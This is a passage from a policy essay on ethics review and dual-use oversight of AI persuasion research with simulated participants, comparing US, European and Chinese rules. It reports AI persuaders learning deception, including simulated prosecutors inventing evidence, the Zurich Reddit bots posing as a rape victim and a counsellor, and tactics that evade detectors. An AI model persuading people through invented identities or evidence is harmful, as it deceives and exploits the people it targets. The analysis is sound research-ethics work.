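Bioethicists have had a similar dispute about group harms, which people suffer because they belong to a group the research concerns, whether or not they took part. *Risks and Safeguards in Social‐Behavioural Research With Adults With Developmental Disabilities* describes these harms, including those from acting on findings, as being as important as risks to participants but less studied. Chapman and colleagues proposed large changes to American boards so they could address group harms. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, shared their concern but opposed the changes.

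Waeiss and colleagues argue that boards are already overburdened, undertrained, and badly equipped to predict distant consequences or deal with the university-company partnerships common in AI research. They also note the lack of strong evidence that complying with boards protects even the participants. They would rather make researchers responsible for the consequences of their work, with help from colleagues, though they admit that such schemes are hard to expand.

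They are equally doubtful about informed consent. Researchers may define the affected group badly, and a person who refuses to take part remains at risk if other members of the group agree. Information scientists call this the "tyranny of the minority". Influence research has the same problem, since a pensioner who declines to help develop a sales technique can still be targeted with it. If the participants are simulated, researchers can develop the technique without consent from anyone in the group.

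The case against boards is less decisive. Poor training and heavy workloads are reasons to improve boards as well as to look elsewhere, and a new body would also need staff and expertise. In the survey by Rothstein and colleagues, the experts from 13 countries thought existing boards were the right bodies to assess wider effects. Those from six countries, including the United States, disagreed, and those from three were unsure. Whether boards are suitable may depend on how a country sets them up. Most American boards belong to the institutions whose research they review, while several other countries have independent, publicly staffed committees with a wider range of expertise.

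### Unpopular findings

A board that can reject research because of its effects on society can also reject it because members dislike the likely conclusions. Commenters on the 1981 regulations raised a related worry, that letting boards judge scientific methods could undermine academic freedom and stifle innovation. HHS dropped the requirement that boards judge methods. At a 1998 meeting of a national bioethics commission, according to a transcript republished by the LSU Medical Research Law Project, Professor Capron suggested that asking boards to judge whether information itself would be harmful was potentially "over the line". He recalled the early AIDS crisis, when people asked whether Haitians were a distinct risk group. Such a finding could stigmatise Haitians, but suppressing it could leave them without a useful warning.

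The risk that board members will judge a study by their own politics is especially great in persuasion research, because so much of it concerns political issues. A member who supports a charge on driving into the city may see a study of messages against the charge as a threat to public health, while a member who opposes the charge may see the same study as a service to democracy. Neither view is a good reason to approve or reject the study.

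The current American rule does not remove this danger, since university officials can still refuse a study after the board approves it. They may worry more than the board does about bad publicity or offended donors. The rule bars the board from considering long-range effects but leaves the decision open to officials, who have fewer ethical criteria to follow.

A board could limit its review to how a technique works, regardless of which opinion it promotes. It could ask whether the chatbot invents facts or exploits confusion, and apply the same standard to messages for and against the driving charge. This would leave less room for political censorship, although members would still disagree about borderline forms of manipulation. A board that looked only at the technique could also block defensive research such as the study by Wei and colleagues.

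## What boards, journals and researchers do in practice

An ethics board can oversee only the projects that reach it. Researchers decide what to submit largely by following their university's guidance, and several American universities have recently updated theirs to cover AI.

### What university guidance asks about

NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Generative AI in Human Subjects Research*, updated in May 2025, lists five situations in which the university's board regulates research with AI: when the AI system interacts with a participant, serves as an intervention, manipulates a participant's environment, analyses data that could identify a participant, or generates information about an individual participant. A chatbot that talks only to invented people meets none of these conditions. A digital twin of someone enrolled in the study would meet the last two.

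The guidance warns researchers about manipulation by AI systems, including "overly persuasive messages" and the targeting of vulnerable people. It advises them to avoid such systems, step in where possible or change the study. But the warning appears under recruitment and consent, so it covers people whom an AI system might talk into joining a study, not people who might see the same messages after the study ends.

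Some of NC State's examples suggest how its board would treat a project that starts without participants. A researcher can train an AI system on unrestricted public videos of people lifting weights without approval, but needs approval to film volunteers. The early stages of a medical AI project may also need no approval if the researchers work only on the system itself. By the same reasoning, the savings chatbot would probably need no approval until the first volunteer used it.

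At that point, however, the board can examine the earlier simulation. NC State asks applicants to explain how an AI system was trained and on what data, and requires full details if the university's own researchers trained it. A board member could therefore learn that the chatbot was rewarded each time a simulated pensioner agreed to move money. The question is meant to protect the volunteers, but it also lets the board ask for the trained chatbot's conversations.

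NC State also bars researchers from putting identifiable data into an AI tool unless the participant has explicitly agreed beforehand. Under the federal rule, boards can often waive consent, so participants at NC State might have more say over digital twins built from their data than the rule requires.

Other universities have taken a lighter approach. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) announced a form on which researchers describe risks such as bias and false statements by the AI, and explain how they will tell participants about the AI. The form covers chatbots used in an intervention and text or images that AI creates for a study. Researchers attach it to their ordinary ethics application, and the university said the form did not change what the board expects. A team without human participants would normally not file an ethics application, so it would not submit the form either.

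San Diego State University (SDSU) asks for a description of the technology, a data plan, a statement on bias and a plan for monitoring the AI. SDSU's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* also forbids researchers to present AI-generated material as real or factual. It tells them to distinguish this material from real material during consent and debriefing (the explanation participants get at the end). A board could use this rule to stop a team from showing volunteers a message that cites an invented study. Neither SDSU's guidance nor Northeastern's announcement mentions simulated participants or what others might later do with the results.

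The offices that write guidance on ethics review have to follow the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. NC State has a form for researchers who are unsure whether they need approval, but it is meant for projects that involve humans, so a team that works only with simulated participants has little reason to fill it in.

### Conference and journal checks

Many simulation projects come from computer science, where researchers often publish at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026), which tests how well language models simulate people's privacy decisions, reproduces the checklist template.

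Two of its questions are about human participants. Authors must describe the instructions and pay that participants received, the risks they faced, and any approval from a review board. If the work involved neither human subjects nor crowdsourcing (paying people online for small tasks), authors answer "not applicable" and justify that answer in a sentence or two.

In another question, authors are asked to discuss the possible negative effects of their work on society, such as disinformation and fake profiles. American boards are told to leave such effects out. Authors should consider harm from the technology when it works as intended, when it gives wrong results and when somebody misuses it. They do not have to speculate about remote uses of basic research, but they should point out any direct path to a harmful application. The path is very direct in the savings study, so the team would have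 to write about the pensioners who might lose money, even though it could truthfully answer "not applicable" to both questions about participants.

The template also has a question about how authors will limit misuse if they release a high-risk model or dataset. Its suggested safeguards are usage guidelines, restricted access and safety filters.

The conference rejects any paper submitted without the checklist. Its reviewers, the senior researchers who supervise them and its ethics reviewers can all see the answers, and reviewers count them as one factor in their decision. However, answering "no" or "not applicable" is generally not a reason for rejection, and the template calls only for a "best faith effort" on safeguards. The savings team would have to write about harm to later targets, but a clear paragraph might be enough, even if the team then released the chatbot to everyone.

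Authors also fill in the checklist too late, when they have finished the research and may already have put the paper online. The version of PrivacySim that Flemings and Annavaram posted still has placeholders for the answers. The checklist controls entry to the conference but does not affect what researchers publish elsewhere.

Complaints can lead to a paper's retraction even when the research had ethical approval. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes an approved study by Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and colleagues. After extensive complaints, the researchers retracted the paper and apologised for the distress it had caused to the community concerned. Such complaints depend on people finding out about the research and recognising themselves in it. A bank customer who moves her savings after talking to a chatbot,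 for example, is unlikely to trace its arguments back to a conference paper.

### What researchers write about ethics

In a blog post from the early months of ChatGPT, the political scientist Kevin Munger compared the ethics statements in three of the first papers on simulated participants. The economist John Horton had written that there were "no human subjects related ethical concerns" with his experiments. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai discussed both bias in language models and the treatment of simulated agents. Argyle and colleagues went further, warning about misuse and supporting calls for a clear ethical standard.

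Munger, in *I strongly feel that this is an insult to life itself*, dismissed all three statements as box-ticking, much like declaring a conflict of interest. This seems too harsh on Argyle and colleagues, who identified the danger to later targets when the method was new. Horton's statement was also correct under the Common Rule. But it is easy to call for someone to set a standard, and Munger is right that none of the statements limited what the researchers did.

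Horton's most useful warning was that, because simulated pilots are so cheap, an experimenter could try many versions of a study and then run only the one with the biggest effect. He was worried about misleading science, and suggested running such experiments through a repository that keeps every version, like a laboratory notebook. In influence research, finding the version with the biggest effect is usually the goal. A record like Horton's would still be valuable, because a board could see which messages a team had tried and rejected before it wrote its plan.

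More recent projects vary in how they deal with misuse, as the five below show.

| Simulation project | People involved | Response to possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* | Volunteers, in a study that a board approved | Advises anyone who optimises persuasion with the simulator to add safeguards |
| *OdysSim* | Participants in earlier studies, under those studies' approvals and consent terms | Lists manipulative dialogue among possible misuses |
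| El and Zou | People who compared sales pitches | Documents the deception that training produced, but releases the simulated audiences |
| Wei and colleagues | Reviewers who checked the automated detector | Tests ways to reduce deception, and releases the code |
| Liu and colleagues | No test on people | Leaves ethical constraints to future work |

Releasing code and simulated audiences lets other researchers check the results and build defences, but the Common Rule does not require anyone outside the team to weigh these benefits against the risk of misuse.

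Studies that test persuasion on people describe many more precautions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had approval from both an ethics committee at Oxford and a research board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants gave consent but were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers told participants at the end which they had been talking to, and gave them the correct answers to factual questions on which the persuader might have misled them.

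*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately exposed people to potentially false claims. The responsible committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the work exempt from full review, which means that someone outside the team had at least looked at the plan. The researchers still warned participants in advance that the information might be inaccurate, and everyone in the conspiracy conditions went through a structured correction before leaving.

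These precautions all concern participants, and can protect them well without making a study's technique any safer. For *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a committee at the University of Amsterdam approved an experiment in which an AI assistant secretly tried to convince people that experts had exaggerated a flood risk. The assistant tailored its answers to some participants' occupations and hobbies, with their knowledge. The researchers did not tell participants about the hidden aim, even afterwards. They judged the risk low because the city, its flood barriers and its budget were all fictional. That is a good argument about the participants, who had no real flood to prepare for, but somebody could use the same technique to persuade people that a real flood risk is exaggerated.

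### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the best-known recent dispute over AI persuasion research, the researchers used real people without telling them. ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies in these debates.

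The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes a system that assigned each new post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. For personalised replies, a language model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on earlier replies that had won deltas.

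For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies. Another language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the winner went onto the forum after a random delay of at least ten minutes. An AI judge, rather than an audience, therefore selected the messages. For the 1,061 posts in the summary, the system wrote almost 17,000 drafts.

| Type of reply | Share that won a delta |
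|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuned on successful replies | 9.0% |
| Written by people | 2.7% |

The figures for AI replies cover only 478 posts because the team excluded posts that were no longer on the forum. The AI replies did far better than the human ones. The difference between personalised and generic replies was small and well within the margin of error, so the results did not show a benefit from profiling people, which the team had done without their consent.

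Many of the replies relied on false identities. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or social identity.

The researchers said that a team member had checked every comment for harmful content before it appeared, so someone presumably read the invented account of statutory rape and allowed it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the team told its profiling model, in the same prompt, that the users had given informed consent and that it should not worry about ethics or privacy.

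### The committee's advice

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed the experiment in April 2024 as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. A university spokeswoman confirmed to The Washington Post (2025) that the committee knew the plan involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules completely.

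The researchers told users only afterwards, and they broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the university said that its committee's recommendations were not legally binding and that responsibility lay with the researchers. The researchers say in their summary that the committee approved the study. Readers would reasonably infer that the committee was satisfied with the plan, which is hard to reconcile with its advice.

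The plan also changed after the review. According to the moderators, the committee had considered arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the lead researcher left the university in September 2024, before the experiment began. The university said that none of its researchers or students were working on the project while it ran. If so, the only committee known to have examined the plan belonged to a university that no longer considered the project its own.

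An American board would have had more power, since researchers covered by the Common Rule cannot start a non-exempt study without approval. But a binding decision still depends on what the board can foresee. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, discussed the case in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers working in a school need permission from its administration. She would also have required the researchers to explain the study to users afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She thought that having the AI pose as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted that she might not have predicted it would do so.

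Simulation could have helped here. If the team had first run its system on old posts without publishing the replies, the false identities would probably have appeared within a few dozen drafts, and the committee could have read those drafts before giving its advice. A board reviewing any persuasion study that uses AI could ask for such a sample, since producing one takes little work and involves no new participants.

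### The aftermath

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect that the other side is a bot. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports both reactions. Gilbert's concern about harm to the community would apply even if no individual user had been harmed.

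Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and the committee promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments. The university at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, but the researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. The canton's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of users, but had not opened a formal investigation and did not yet know whether the university or individuals would be responsible. In 2026, Jaidka and Ahmed described the consequences as the warning, the account bans and the removal of the draft paper.

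The moderators had opposed publication because they thought it would reward the researchers and encourage others. But the summary had already circulated, and Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments so people could see what had happened. Jaidka and Ahmed labelled the comments by persuasive tactic and published the result. They treated their project as exempt from board review because the posts were "non-human" and contained no personally identifiable information.

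Their reasoning follows the usual definition of a human subject, and their purpose was to help people audit AI systems. But the dataset records how AI systems tried to persuade thousands of unwitting readers, so it could help someone build a persuader as well as a detector. Once the tactics were collected as AI-written text, nobody had to ask a board about either use.

### OpenAI's test as an alternative

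The moderators argued that the experiment was unnecessary because OpenAI had studied the same question without experimenting on people who had not consented. If OpenAI could find a more ethical design, they wrote, university researchers should be able to as well.

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety document released with the model in early 2025, describes a persuasion test based on existing discussions from the forum ChangeMyView. OpenAI's models wrote replies to old posts, and human evaluators rated the persuasiveness of these replies and the original human ones. No one posted the new replies on the forum. A model's score was the chance that evaluators would rate one of its replies above a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-3.5 scored 38%, and the later o1-mini scored 77%. OpenAI concluded that o3-mini was about as persuasive as people but not better than the best human writers.

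The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* misleadingly describes OpenAI's test as a simulated version of the forum. The posts and ratings came from real people, but OpenAI did not target anyone without their knowledge. The same document describes two tests that did use simulated targets, in which a model tried to manipulate GPT-4o into donating money or trick it into saying a particular word.

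OpenAI's test also measures something slightly different. An evaluator can find an argument persuasive without changing their mind, whereas a delta comes from the person who held the opinion. The Zurich team defended field experiments on similar grounds, arguing that paid participants who know researchers are watching may not behave as they would in ordinary life. This criticism is fair and applies even more strongly to simulated participants.

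But it does not justify the covert design. Hurst's test for research without consent includes whether another scientific method could answer the question, and whether the extra knowledge is worth going without consent. To learn whether personalised arguments beat generic ones, the team could have asked volunteers to share their posting histories and debate the system. It could also have asked for help from the moderators, who had worked with other researchers before and told Retraction Watch they were happy to provide data. The covert experiment mainly added a success rate under everyday conditions on one forum, which seems too little to justify deceiving its members.

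Boards that accept this argument will often recommend that researchers studying deception use old data or simulated participants. This is clearly better for forum users, but it does not remove every concern about them. If the Zurich team had built digital twins from posting histories, it would have deceived nobody on Reddit but would still have profiled people who never agreed to it. Researchers who use existing posts also tend to report little about oversight. A 2021 study of papers that used Reddit data, cited by Retraction Watch, found that only 13.9% mentioned ethics review or a similar term. Some of the others may not have needed review, but readers could not tell whether anyone had checked.

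The recommendation could make things worse for later targets. A team could build the same system, let it invent the same rape survivors and trauma counsellors, and improve it against simulated posters until it won as many deltas as possible. The Zurich experiment came to light because the researchers eventually had to explain themselves to the people they had used, whose moderators could file a complaint and publish the details. A study on a simulated forum has no participants to debrief and no moderators who could complain.

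## Whether dual-use research rules reach behavioural studies

Dual-use rules apply when someone could use what a study produces to do serious harm. They do not require a participant to protect or a complaint from a moderator, so in principle they could cover a persuasion study that involves no people. Most of these rules, however, arose from disputes about viruses.

Export-control law also uses the term "dual use", but for goods with both civilian and military uses. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, trace the standard definition of dual-use research of concern to a 2004 American report known as the Fink Report. The definition covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly divert, or that could threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.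 The American policies that followed limited the definition to biology, though its wording does not require this.

### The American policies

In 2011 a dispute broke out over two research groups that had found how to make a dangerous bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. The researchers said their work would help identify threatening strains early, while critics feared an accident or a weapon. In 2012 the US government published a policy requiring federal agencies to check the life-science projects they funded for dual-use research of concern. A second policy, in 2014, gave universities and other institutions some responsibility for this oversight, and separate guidance on potential pandemic pathogens followed in 2017.

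The government combined these strands in a single policy in 2024, but it never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered its science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

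On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) finally issued its policy for "stopping" high-risk life sciences research. The policy mainly targets dangerous gain-of-function research. To qualify, a project must work with a biological agent and seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to detect. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

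The policy does not cover influence research, whether the participants are real or simulated, because the first condition requires a biological agent. This has to be something like a microorganism, an infectious material or a toxin of biological origin, and a persuasive message is none of these. The second condition is broader. It includes damage to the economy and national security, and it mentions information hazards. Researchers must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks alongside biological ones. A technique that cost thousands of pensioners their savings, or discredited an election, might well meet this second condition.

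Where the policy applies, it is much stricter than ethics review. The lead researcher must declare in writing whether the project might be dangerous. If it might, a committee of at least five life-science experts at the institution assesses it. A single federal body independent of the institution then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible. Agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future life-science funding.

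One of its duties would suit influence research well. A scientist whose funded project unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the simulated prosecutors began to invent far more evidence during training, which nobody had planned. No American rule requires a team to stop or tell anyone when it sees this happen.

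Under the policy, institutions that receive federal life-science funding must screen all their life-science research, including projects with other funding. The government only "strongly" encourages other institutions to do the same. Stopping dangerous research everywhere would require new legislation, and a working group is to consider how to handle privately funded work. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, so nobody yet knows how strictly they will apply the policy.

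### Designing something and making it

The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even if researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The policy applies if a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

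This division makes sense in biology because turning a design into a weapon takes much more work. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) describes an experiment with software that normally checks whether possible new drugs are toxic. Researchers changed its settings to look for toxic molecules instead, and within hours it had identified thousands, most of them previously unknown. Somebody who wanted to use one would still have to synthesise it, check that it was stable and find out what it did in the body. Each step takes skill and equipment, and gives a supplier or regulator a chance to notice.

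Influence research has no equivalent of the laboratory. Once the savings chatbot has been trained on simulated pensioners, it is the same software the bank would give its customers. A persuasive message is even easier to use, since anyone can copy and send it. If a government applied the American division unchanged to influence research, the exemption would cover almost the whole process of developing a technique.

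The best argument for keeping the division is that results from simulated participants often fail to transfer to real people. If a team has 108 promising messages and ten of them work, it does not yet have a reliable technique, and it cannot do harm without an audience. On this view, testing the messages on real people is equivalent to making the virus, so the rules should begin there.

That would at least cover the bank's launch, which no ethics board would normally see. But it would often be too late, because a company can find out which messages work by sending them to customers, some of whom will lose money before anyone knows the answer. A biologist has to build a designed virus to find out whether it works, but can do so in a sealed laboratory.

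It might be more useful to distinguish between measuring a technique and releasing it. A would-be fraudster who reads a paper on how often persuaders lie still has plenty of work to do, but very little if a trained persuader is available for anyone to download. Training code falls in between, because a user still has to run it, though that takes only computing power and some technical skill.

### Advice in Germany and elsewhere in Europe

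In 2014 Germany's main public research funder, the German Research Foundation (DFG), and the national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, decided to set up a Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research. The bird flu dispute prompted this too, but the committee's definition of security-relevant research covers every discipline, not only biology.

Research is security-relevant if it could produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm "human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence". It is "of concern" if the misuse could be direct and the damage significant. The listed harms cover the loss of pensioners' savings, which are property, and arguably manipulation, which can harm people's dignity or freedom. In their report for the Joint Committee, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert also name the behavioural sciences,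 whose results could make disinformation campaigns more efficient, and warn that psychological research could support the manipulation of individuals.

So a simulated persuasion study can clearly be security-relevant under the German definition. Whether it is of concern depends on how direct the misuse would be. Leopoldina's *The Handling of Security-Relevant Research in Germany*, an overview for researchers, suggests considering what abilities, specialist knowledge and equipment a misuser would need. By that standard, the savings chatbot looks more concerning than one of the Joint Committee's examples, the creation of a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, because copying that work takes extremely advanced expertise. However, the possible damage from a smallpox-like virus is far greater.

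Another of the committee's examples, a 2021 study by Frissen, is much closer to influence research. It examined how extremist Islamist material online relates to radicalisation in young people, looking at which characteristics make people susceptible and which media affect them most. Beheading videos were the most popular material but had little potential to radicalise. The online magazines of Islamic State and al-Qaeda had the greatest effect on thinking, though few people looked for them. The findings could help people design deradicalisation programmes and could also help a terrorist group recruit.

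A conventional ethics board would ask whether seeing or discussing such material might harm the young people in the study. The Joint Committee's example is about other young people, whom a recruiter might later approach using the findings. It shows that a dual-use body can treat knowledge about who is easy to influence, and how, as a possible source of harm, though nothing in the example says that researchers should have abandoned the study.

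The Joint Committee has also published questions for local committees to ask, and most of them apply unchanged to the savings chatbot. They cover whether somebody could have obtained the same result from published work, how likely direct misuse is, how much damage it would do, whether countermeasures exist, and what harm might follow from not doing the research. They also cover whether the committee should review the project again later, when the risks are easier to judge. For a persuader, that would mean reading its conversations after training, when any deceptive tactics have appeared.

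By 1 September 2024 the Joint Committee knew of at least 122 local committees or similar bodies, which advised more than 300 research institutions. Most of these institutions have a specialised committee. Just over a third rely on an ordinary research ethics committee with a wider remit, whose application forms still concentrate on the welfare of participants. The ethics form of the informatics department at the University of Hamburg asks about possible misuse as well as about participants and data, so the misuse question would still apply to a study that simulates its participants.

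These committees advise researchers, who remain responsible for deciding whether to go ahead. The Joint Committee's model statutes say that researchers "should" seek advice on projects with significant risks. The DFG asks applicants whose projects carry a direct risk of serious misuse to explain the balance of risks and benefits and how they will reduce the risks. If a university's own rules require its committee to be involved, the applicant should attach the committee's statement. The higher education laws of the German states of Brandenburg, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein explicitly call for research ethics committees to play a part.

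Between 2016 and 2023 the committees discussed at least 124 cases and advised outright against nine. Some cases came from psychology, the humanities and political science, so the committees have some experience with behavioural research. Many committees did not answer the surveys that produced these figures, so the true number of cases is probably much higher.

The more detailed results for 2022 and 2023 suggest that the committees mostly worried about things other than persuasion. They reported 30 projects, of which seven were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science. The respondents gave no subject for the other 15. The committees advised completely against two projects, one because it was clearly an arms collaboration and the other because the Chinese partners worked with the Chinese military. The report describes no cases from those years that concern persuasion. The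 German system could review a simulated influence study, but there is no published evidence that it has done so.

A committee at the University of Antwerp in Belgium has a similar role. The university's board of governors founded it on 30 May 2023 to advise on misuse, human rights and security. Researchers can consult it if their results might have a military application, if criminals or terrorists might misuse them, or if the work might involve human rights violations or foreign interference. The savings chatbot could qualify because of the risk of fraud. These criteria less clearly cover a chatbot that legally talks people into a poor investment or a legal political campaign that exploits voters' fears.

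According to the Leopoldina, the ethics self-assessment for the EU's Horizon Europe programme also covers the risks of misuse, and some proposals need ethics approval. An applicant who plans to train a persuader on simulated people therefore has to consider these risks before the project starts, whereas a researcher submitting a conference paper does not. However, the applicant is the first to judge the risk and has an interest in getting the grant.

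### China's review of AI research

China comes closest to requiring review of a study with no human participants. In 2023, ten government and scientific bodies issued trial measures on ethics review, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures cover research on people and animals, as well as work that directly involves neither if it could raise ethical problems for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

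The measures apply to companies as well as universities, hospitals and research institutes. Organisations in fields such as AI must set up a review committee of at least seven members if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee can reject a project, and any decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members present. It must normally check approved projects at least once a year, and it can suspend or end them.

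Projects on a special list also need a second review by a panel of outside experts, organised by a government department. Jiang, writing in the South China Morning Post, reported that the list contained seven types of research when the rules took effect in December 2023. One of them, according to Asia News Network's *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*, is the development of algorithms and systems that can "mobilize public opinion and guide social consciousness". A system trained to win votes seems to belong on the list, even if it has only interacted with simulated voters.

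In April 2026 China added measures specifically for AI, also on a trial basis. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, they cover AI research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order or health, among other things. The applicant must describe the algorithm, where the data come from, what the finished product will be used for and which groups it is meant for, and must assess the ethical risks of the expected use. The savings team would therefore have to tell the committee about the bank's customers before training began, which no American ethics board can require.

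The committee then considers whether the project contributes to human well-being and whether its risks are reasonable given the benefits. It also considers fairness (including protection from "algorithmic exploitation"), control, transparency, accountability and privacy. It normally has 30 days to decide. For projects on the expert list, it must normally review them again at least every six months.

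Some AI projects must also go through the expert stage. Geopolitechs lists projects that affect public opinion or "psychological behavior" as examples. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, reports that the measures single out "human-machine fusion systems" that significantly affect people's behaviour, psychological state or health. That phrase seems to mean technology more closely connected to the user than a chatbot, such as a brain implant, though an official could interpret it more widely. The savings chatbot would probably need the committee's approval but not the experts', because it changes individual customers' decisions rather than public opinion. This is an inference from translations and press reports, and Chinese officials may disagree.

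Some projects can also avoid the full process. A committee can use a simplified procedure, with as few as two members, if the risks are no greater than those of daily life. The bank could argue, as it might in the United States, that people deal with persuasive salesmen every day. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) adds that projects can skip the expert review if they have already met the approval requirements in certain regulated areas.

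It is still unclear how well any of this works. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected regions to find practical ways to carry out the reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

The Chinese rules also have a political purpose. CSET translated an earlier draft of the AI measures as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, and the accompanying summary says committees were to confirm that technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". A reviewer applying this standard may stop a system that spreads lies about a vaccine, but may also stop one that spreads accurate criticism of the government, and has little reason to object to one that promotes official policy. For other countries, the Chinese measures are good evidence that a government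 can require ethics review of work that has no human participants, but they also show the risk of letting officials decide which kinds of influence are harmful.

The table below applies each set of rules to a university team that trains the savings chatbot entirely on invented pensioners. The last column is an inference from the wording of the rules.

| Rules | What triggers review | Who reviews | Power over the project | Does the chatbot count? |
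|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2026 | Dangerous work with a biological agent | The institution, then a federal body | Can cut off federal funding | No |
| Germany | Possible serious misuse, in any discipline | A local committee | Usually advice only | Yes, if the team asks for advice |
| University of Antwerp | Possible military, criminal or terrorist misuse, among other risks | A university committee | Advice only | Yes, if fraud is a realistic risk |
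| Horizon Europe | An application for EU money | The applicant, with ethics approval for some projects | Can make approval a condition | Yes, if the team applies |
| China | Ethical risks from AI research or development | The organisation's committee, then experts for listed projects | Can reject, suspend or end it | Probably, but without the expert stage |

### A dual-use test for language models

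Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose extending the dual-use framework to generative AI. They reword for language models each of the seven criteria that an American biosecurity board drew up in 2007. Those criteria closely resemble the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not discuss simulated participants, so the right-hand column below applies their criteria to the studies described earlier.

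| Original concern | Reworded for language models | In a simulated persuasion study |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Produces very persuasive disinformation, or makes a malicious human campaign more effective | Applies if training makes a deceptive persuader more effective |
| Defeats immunity or vaccines | Develops faster than fact-checking and other countermeasures | Applies if the persuader practises on sceptical listeners |
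| Resists treatment or evades detection | Behaves in unpredictable or undetectable ways | Applies if the persuader learns tactics that a detector misses |
| Spreads more easily | Disguises malicious intent, and writes faster than people can keep control of | Applies to most automated persuaders |
| Infects new hosts | Costs so little that many more people can misuse it | Applies, because simulation is cheap |
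| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes society more dependent on AI and less trusting of information | Applies only weakly |
| Creates a new agent | Finds new ways to do harm, or tailors content to particular targets | Applies if training produces new deceptive tactics |

A persuasion study can meet most of these criteria, which seems to support the proposal. But some would apply to almost any project that makes a language model better or cheaper. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this and conclude that research on powerful generative AI in general should count as dual-use research of concern. That may be a fair judgement about the technology, but it does not help a committee decide which projects to read carefully.

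The original biological wording works better in two places. In biology, "host range" means the kinds of victim an agent can infect, whereas the reworded version is about how many people can become attackers. The biological sense is more revealing for persuasion because a committee might want to know whether a technique works on groups it was not designed for. For example, the persuader that Liu and colleagues trained against one language model also persuaded two others. Similarly, a study that finds lonely pensioners especially easy to persuade does not make them more susceptible, but a fraudster could use it to choose whom to approach, so identifying susceptible groups deserves its own criterion.

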